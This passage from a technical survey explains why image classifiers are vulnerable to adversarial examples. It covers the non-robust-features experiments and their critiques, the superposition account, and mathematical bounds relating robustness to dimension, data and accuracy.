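The first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues began by training a robust ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with adversarial training and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier that works on the activations of the layer before it, so they treated those activations, g(x), as the features the network uses. They then built a new image x_r for each training image x:

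1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as the starting point.
2. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible.
3. Give the result the label of x.

The new image should match x in every feature that the robust network uses. Its other features should keep their values from the random starting image, and so carry no information about the label. This assumes that the pixel changes do not affect those other features. The researchers trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the unmodified test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure, taking g from an ordinary network.

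| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

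Ordinary training on the altered images produced a partly robust network. Because the researchers changed the images but not the training method, this is causal evidence that robustness depends on the dataset as well as the training procedure. The results held when the new network had a different architecture from the robust source network, so the images do not merely encode the source network's weights. They do carry information about how the source network behaves, however, and the new network recovered less than a third of the source network's robustness at the larger perturbation budget.

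Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested networks trained on such images with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Robust accuracy was about 19% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and about 12% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The second budget allows larger changes, since changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.87. The ℓ2 figure also ranged from 8 to 21% depending on whether training included random flips, crops and colour changes. Training on the images alone therefore does provide robustness, but the amount is modest and depends on the details of training.

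### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

The second experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones misleading. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then attacked every training image to push it towards a chosen wrong class t and relabelled it as t. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step attack that moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. With 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the images looked almost unchanged.

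In one version, t was random, and in the other it was always the next class on the list. The second training set therefore had thousands of images that looked like birds to a person but were labelled "cat", and cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible objects would label ordinary birds as cats and get nearly every test image wrong.

The researchers trained new networks on these sets alone and tested them on ordinary images with the correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes.

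| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Although none of its training images had a correct label, the network trained with shifted labels gave ordinary CIFAR-10 test images the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. Guessing would score 10%. The baseline is less clear on Restricted ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories.

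Because a fixed rule set the labels, only the perturbation connected the label "cat" with actual cats. This is strong causal evidence that perturbations from an ordinary attack contain patterns that predict the class of normal photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the result reversed, and 5.8% of labels were correct while 65.5% were shifted. The 43.7% accuracy does not show how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% depends on such patterns, since a network can learn a feature that it would use less if better ones were available.

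To test whether shared fragile patterns also explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels, whose perturbations were made for a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also, after normal training, fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is a correlation across only five architectures, which could differ in other ways that affect both results.

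### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies, including one by Gilmer and Hendrycks on distribution shift. Two of the replies offered other explanations for what the new networks had learned. The original team answered the replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that the attack might add faint traces of robust features to the images. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, the feature is uncorrelated with the new labels. But an attack towards "cat" can raise it by 0.1 and one towards "dog" can lower it by 0.1, which creates a weak correlation that a network could learn.

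To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a linear model trained to be robust, because the robustness of linear features can be proved. A linear classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the randomly labelled set. This is a lower bound on the leak, because more complex robust features could leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result, but the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. After training on the set with shifted labels, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The leak therefore weakens the result for random labels but not the one for shifted labels, and Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the shifted version partly for this reason.

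Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that this network misclassified, each labeled with its wrong prediction. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels scored 91.04% on real digits.

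Wallace calls this distillation, the transfer of what one network has learned to another through its answers. A network's mistakes contain information about the rules it follows. On this view, the experiment with perturbed images is another case of copying a network through its errors, and need not reveal anything special about perturbations. He also ran a small test on 32 points with random labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. A network trained on adversarial versions of the points still gave the original labels for 23 of the 32, against 16 expected from guessing. But the first network had memorised those points, so the test did not measure accuracy on new data.

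Engstrom and colleagues accept that the networks copy features and argue that this supports their case. If the first network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will mislabel some other animals on green backgrounds as frogs, and a second network trained on those mistakes can learn the same association. The second network would do badly on new photographs unless the copied features were good predictors. Wallace's labels come from a network and reflect what it learned, whereas the shifted labels in the other experiment follow a rule fixed in advance, so any information about the first network must come through the perturbations. Wallace shows that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but the perturbations may still contain useful information.

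### What a non-robust feature can look like

The experiments infer non-robust features from what a network learns, without identifying any. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for concrete ones among linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values. If a is the list of weights, then

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

For an ℓ2 budget, ‖a‖\* is the ordinary length of a. The term ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. The attacker reduces the usefulness by a fixed amount, which is the largest possible shift measured in standard deviations. In the invented example, the second number has a standard deviation of 0.14 across both classes combined, so a shift of 0.2 lowers its usefulness of 0.71 by 1.41.

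Goh applied the formula to trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the images vary. The fine-grained patterns were less robust than the coarse ones, but also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile. He could build a feature that was both, either by adding together many weak, fragile ones, each with the sign that helped classification, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition, although its useful part is robust.

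Engstrom and colleagues agree that this is a flaw in the definition. The experiment with shifted labels is stricter than the definition. If networks used only mixtures of this kind, an attack would reverse the useless part and leave the useful part pointing to the visible class. The new network would then learn to give ordinary images the shifted labels, but it mostly did not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every data distribution contains non-robust features. In 2019 there was still no precise definition that separated the two constructions.

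### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some perturbations do seem to be flaws of one network. Nakkiran searched for them by adding a second condition to the attack. Besides the network f that he wanted to fool, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then looked for a perturbed image x that minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

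where L is the loss, t the target class and y the correct one. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. This should remove any pattern that all the networks have learned. He tested the results on a freshly trained network, and then repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | After training on the perturbed images: correct labels | After training on the perturbed images: shifted labels |
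|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. An attack can therefore succeed without using useful patterns. The PGD rows also show that the balance between visible and hidden features depends on the attack. With the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation. Nakkiran used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, compared with 0.5 in the original experiment, so the ℓ2 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 43.7%.

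He also built a task that he believes has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 noisy examples, and changes of only 0.01 then changed its predictions on almost every test image. A network trained for just one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability came from forcing the network to fit the wrong labels, which requires sharp bends in the boundary between the classes.

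Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing flaws such as overfitting will not remove all of them. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer, and the new dataset fell on the trend line from their test of five architectures. The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. Ordinary attacks find perturbations that contain useful patterns, and finding perturbations without them takes a special search.

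Nakkiran also describes a security risk. If someone perturbs every cat in a training set towards "deer" but keeps the label "cat", the network should learn to associate the deer pattern with "cat" and therefore label ordinary deer as cats. By symmetry with the original experiment, he calculates that imperceptible changes to the CIFAR-10 training images could make a network give the shifted label to 43.7% of test images, even though every training label is correct.

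### Features tied to the training method

If non-robust features belong to the data, they might also be useful to networks trained for other tasks. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise. After this training, they added a linear classifier to each network and trained it with labels.

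They followed the procedure of the first experiment to make two versions of each dataset, a robust version built from a robust supervised network and a non-robust version built from an ordinary one. Each score is the accuracy after training on the altered images divided by the accuracy after training on the originals. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 with the robust version and 0.433 with the non-robust version. The lowest score among the four methods, including supervised learning, was 0.791 with the robust version and 0.307 with the non-robust version. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust version scored 0.645 with supervised learning, 0.141 with diffusion modelling and 0.074 with contrastive learning.

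The patterns are therefore nearly useless for self-supervised learning on the harder dataset and weakly useful on CIFAR-10. Results were similar in the reverse test, where CIFAR-10 images built to hold the non-robust features of a contrastive network led to 60.02% accuracy for contrastive learning and 18.71% for supervised learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

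Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not real features but shortcuts tied to one way of training. This conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful" than the original definition, which only requires a feature to predict the label of ordinary images. The shifted-label experiment shows that some fragile patterns do this. A pattern can predict the label well and still help little in filling in a hidden patch. Li and colleagues' results do undermine the idea that the data alone determine which fragile patterns a network will learn. Engstrom and colleagues had already disclaimed that idea, saying that some features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

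### More features than dimensions

Another explanation starts from how a network stores information, and it uses the word "feature" differently. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations, whether or not that property predicts a label. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but the researchers found that a layer in a small network can store more features than it has activations when most features are absent from most inputs. They call this superposition.

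In the simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition", a network has two dimensions in which to store five features. If all the features are usually present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

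Storing features this way causes interference. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ the strength with which the feature is present. The layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The second term is the interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. Ordinary inputs contain few features, so the total interference stays small, and a negative bias in the next step can suppress it.

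An attacker can greatly change the reading of one feature by making small changes to many others that overlap with it. If 100 features are represented by unit-length directions in 20 dimensions, the root mean square dot product between different directions is at least 0.2. Suppose every dot product is 0.2 in size and the attacker can change each feature by 0.05. Changing feature j alone moves its reading by 0.05. Changing the other 99, each with the sign that helps, moves it by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. The arithmetic is like that of the linear explanation, with overlaps between features in place of weights. These overlaps would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the features the attacker changes have nothing in common except that they overlap with feature j.

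### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. The network compresses the features x to h = Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. The model has no images or classes, so an attack's success is measured by how much it increases the reconstruction error. Attacks could change the input by up to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 norm.

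The researchers first varied superposition by training 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Models that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable. The one clear exception was when features formed opposite pairs, in which activating one feature gives the other a negative reading that the ReLU sets to zero.

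They then varied robustness by training new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data. In the models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large after adversarial training. Many of these models were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

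Both tests involve interventions, so they support causal claims about the toy model in both directions. The first is less well controlled than the second because making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, and either could affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make an attack harder, so the change in inputs would hide part of the effect rather than create it.

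Real image networks are harder to study because nobody has a list of the features they represent. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They roughly estimated superposition by training sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The reconstruction should be worse if the layer represents more features. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors when the autoencoders used the same number of directions.

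Adversarial training changed something in the real networks, but whether that was superposition is an inference. Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error. However, the activations of a robust network might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the network stores its features. The researchers also counted active directions under attack. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts, but the one-step attack raised it only to 128. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might also need more directions because attacked images are unfamiliar. The researchers did not test in a real network whether changing superposition changes robustness, the causal direction that matters most for the claim in the paper's title.

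Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to such a test by controlling the width of a layer. In their toy classifier, a matrix W_e compresses the input into a narrow layer, and each class c has a direction w_c in that layer. The ℓ2 perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Perturbations found by PGD matched this formula with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This close match is unsurprising, because in a linear network the best direction is the same for every input. The more informative result is that the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the feature arrangements of separately trained models became more similar.

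Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets, and report that successful attacks showed the structure they had predicted. They conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but is not necessary for it. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues successfully attacked supports the claim that superposition is not necessary, since it had no hidden layer in which to pack features.

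### Whether the two accounts compete

The non-robust feature account concerns which patterns in the data a network relies on, and the superposition account concerns how the network stores what it has learned, so both could be true of the same network. In the August 2026 preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi links them directly, proposing that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

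One experiment used a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, in which the robust features were chosen in advance. Thirty randomly chosen features were multiplied by 6 and labeled robust, and the other 70 were multiplied by 0.2 and labeled non-robust. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary model dropped no features at the two highest levels.

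The comparison shows that adversarial training caused the toy model to drop the small features. It is much weaker evidence about non-robust features in photographs, because the data were set up so that "non-robust" meant small. When each feature is present 10% of the time, a small feature that is present has a value of about 0.19, while the attacker's budget is close to 1, so the attack can wipe out several such features at once. The model is also graded on reconstruction, where a large feature contributes about 900 times as much to the squared error as a small one, so dropping the small ones adds little to the error. The original definition of a non-robust feature depends on the feature's link with a label, but this setup has no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that his version of the definition is an approximation.

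He also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the model kept. His formula for interference, WWᵀ, compares the 20 hidden dimensions with one another rather than the 100 features, so it is unclear what that measurement means.

The accounts differ on what a perturbation contains. On one, it adds patterns that are common in real cats, so any network that can detect those patterns could learn from it. On the superposition account, it activates unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat" inside one network, so a new network that stores its features differently should learn little. The shifted-label experiment favours the first account, since new networks, including ones with other architectures, learned the correct classes. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the superposition account, though he traced his black-and-white example to overfitting and did not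 measure superposition. Supporters of that account can reply that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, as Stevinson and colleagues found in their toy models. That would let interference transfer, but a new network would still need some link between the overlapping features and real cats to label ordinary photographs correctly.

Robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean images, but this gives little reason to prefer either account, because both predict a drop like the one from 95.25% to 90.83% in the first experiment. Giving up non-robust features removes information that helps with ordinary photographs, and reducing superposition leaves room for fewer features.

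## Mathematical models of why adversarial examples exist

The experiments on non-robust features and superposition examined particular networks, whereas a proof can cover every possible classifier, but only for data that satisfy its assumptions. Researchers have used mathematical models to trace adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space, a conflict between accuracy and robustness, a shortage of data or parameters, and the training algorithm. They disagree mostly about which of these models best describes photographs.

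### Small error sets in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a task in which the correct class of every point is known exactly. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which. In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points along their sphere, keeping their true class the same, still found errors. On the inner sphere, the errors it found were on average 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

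The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over the sphere. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

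The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shapes have the smallest surrounding region for their size. A round cap is the error set of a given size that is furthest from the other points on average. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, the same cap starts at a height of 0.10, and nearly all the surface lies close to the equator. Since even a cap is close to typical points, no other arrangement of the errors can keep them away from those points.

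Sixty trained networks of three designs came close to this limit. The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the designs, a network with quadratic units, reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data.

MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry therefore allows far more robust digit classifiers at the same clean accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

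### Errors in noise and the nearest boundary

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula for the distribution of random noise, which has no known equivalent for photographs, to link adversarial examples on real images to errors on the same kind of images with noise added.

Suppose the boundary around an image's class is flat and lies at a distance D. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels there are. The noisy image crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives

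D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. The noise vector is much longer, at about σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image (n = 150,528). A classifier that fails on 1% of random changes of length 39 therefore also fails on a chosen change about 170 times shorter.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than predicted. The formula is less reliable for single images. For one picture of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack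 found one at 0.189, but an attack that could choose any class found an error at 0.024.

These results are compatible with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that gradients change a lot between an image and its adversarial version, because the boundary can be nearly flat even if the network's scores on either side are far from linear.

A theorem about Gaussian noise does not require a flat decision boundary. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of an image's noisy versions, with μ below one half, then at least half of those versions are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a given μ and σ, a flat boundary gives the largest median distance to an error. The Gaussian assumption holds exactly even for real photographs, because researchers add the noise themselves. The theorem covers only the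 noisy versions, and the clean image could be farther from any error. Networks that resist small perturbations better usually also do better in noise, but one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network and did no better in noise.

Errors on noisy images are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but 77.5% on test images with the same noise.

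### Proofs that no classifier can escape

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that does not depend on the classifier's error rate. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The theorem concerns a class whose label covers at most half of the cube, and whose images have a probability density of at most U. Density is 1 everywhere if the images are spread evenly, and U grows as they crowd together. With probability at least

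1 − U·exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

a random image from the class is either mislabelled or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different label. For U = 1 and ε = 1, that is 99.97% of images, in a cube whose diagonal is 55 for CIFAR-10.

The proof starts from the region with other labels, which fills at least half of the cube. Another isoperimetric inequality shows that extending this region by ε in every direction covers nearly the whole cube. Only images outside the extended region can be safe, so the safe share of the class is at most U times the volume left uncovered.

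Natural images fill only a tiny part of the cube, so U is enormous. Suppose every pixel value in a class of CIFAR-10 images stayed in the lower half of its range, and the images were otherwise spread evenly. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, whereas the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Real photographs fill a far smaller part of the cube than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. For ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a probability below zero even for images spread evenly over the whole cube.

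Shafahi and colleagues showed that a high pixel count does not by itself make images more vulnerable to adversarial examples. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the length of the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, and so does the length of the image vector. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this rule. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, but they could not measure U for either dataset.

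Human vision also casts doubt on the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. The theorem applies to anything that assigns labels, including a person, so if it held for photographs with tiny perturbations, people would be fooled too. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, take human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist.

The results also depend on how a proof defines an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) distinguishes proofs that count any change in the classifier's answer from proofs that count only answers that are wrong for the altered image. Gilmer and colleagues count only wrong answers. Shafahi and colleagues count any change, so even a perfect classifier is vulnerable wherever two classes actually meet.

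### Leaving the set of possible images

If natural images occupy a thin sheet, or manifold, within pixel space, a perturbation might fool a network by pushing an image off it. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly where the manifold ends. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) therefore generated images of curves from a formula and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself.

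The network's clean accuracy was 98.75%. A barely visible attack on the pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, reduced it to 12.86%. A second attack changed the numbers that generate the curve, so every altered image was still a possible curve, and the correct answer was recomputed each time. At its most effective budget, this attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, and the remaining mistakes tended to be on curves that people also find hard.

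On this task, most adversarial examples lie outside the data distribution, whereas on the sphere task Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the sphere itself. A theorem about errors among valid images could therefore be true and still not apply to most of the adversarial examples that attacks find in pixel space.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some data the most accurate classifier cannot be robust. In its example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η = 3/√d, the average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so it predicts y more accurately than the strong feature does.

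With d = 10,000, η is only 0.03. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The theorem states that, against this attacker, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

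An attacked image with label +1 and a correct strong feature has a strong feature of +1 and weak features centred on −η. An unaltered image with label −1 and a misleading strong feature has the same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The attacked images are 19 times as common, which explains the factor of 19. More data cannot help, because the two kinds of image would be indistinguishable even if the distribution were known perfectly.

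Robust networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of similar design. The average gap ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the four groups of models in *VanillaBench*. It is an open question whether this loss is unavoidable for photographs.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Their theorem assumes that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class containing the closest possible image. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. The assumption fails for the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem because its classes overlap.

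Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

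The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the largest allowed perturbation, as the theorem requires.

These measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because random points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart. If we drew 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with 3,072 weak features, the closest two from opposite classes would, by a rough calculation, differ by about 3.8 in some feature. That is 35 times the 0.11 that the attacker needs, so the examples would pass the same test even though their classes overlap and the conflict is real. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finite samples cannot prove that whole distributions are separated. The case for separation rests more on human vision, but Tsipras and colleagues dispute that too. They point out that people score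 below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

Training may not produce a robust classifier even where one exists. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 43.5% on test images and about 50 points higher on training images. The network had learned to resist attacks on its training images, which suggests that it had too little data to do the same on new ones.

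### How much data robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes with Gaussian distributions. According to Prach and Lampert's summary, one training example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes on the order of ε²√d/log d examples in d dimensions.

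Noise in a linear classifier's weights can have little effect on clean accuracy, because it mostly cancels, but an attacker can make all of it count in the same direction. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a mean of +1 or −1, with all the signs reversed in the other class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the classifier uses a single labelled example as its weights, the score for a new example averages 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values average about 4, so ε = 0.5 lowers the score by about 20,000 and nearly every example is misclassified. Using the mean of 25 training examples instead shrinks the weights' average absolute value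 to about 1.2. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and nearly every example is still classified correctly.

Prach and Lampert proved that learning a robust classifier can take exponentially more data than learning one that is accurate on clean inputs. In their task, all but one of the features are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule maps them to the label. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A classifier that reads this sign has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can set the feature to zero. A robust classifier exists, since the other features determine the label, but learning an arbitrary rule requires seeing nearly every combination of their values. With 23 features, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and no algorithm trained on 50,000 examples averages more than 51% robust accuracy over all possible rules.

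The labels of photographs don't follow arbitrary rules, so the exponential figure is a worst case. Prach and Lampert looked for the same structure in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into their main directions of variation. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left about 2% of the total variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. The top 16 directions held 72% of the variance but gave only about 43% accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that generalise well and strong ones that generalise badly. In the same experiments, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to the robust accuracy that Prach and Lampert could guarantee.

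### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke asked how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so a small L prevents tiny perturbations from having large effects. They assumed that the labels contain some noise, that the network's training error is below the noise level, and that the data satisfy an isoperimetric inequality like the one for the sphere. Under these assumptions, a network with p parameters trained on n examples in d dimensions must have L at least on the order of √(nd/p).

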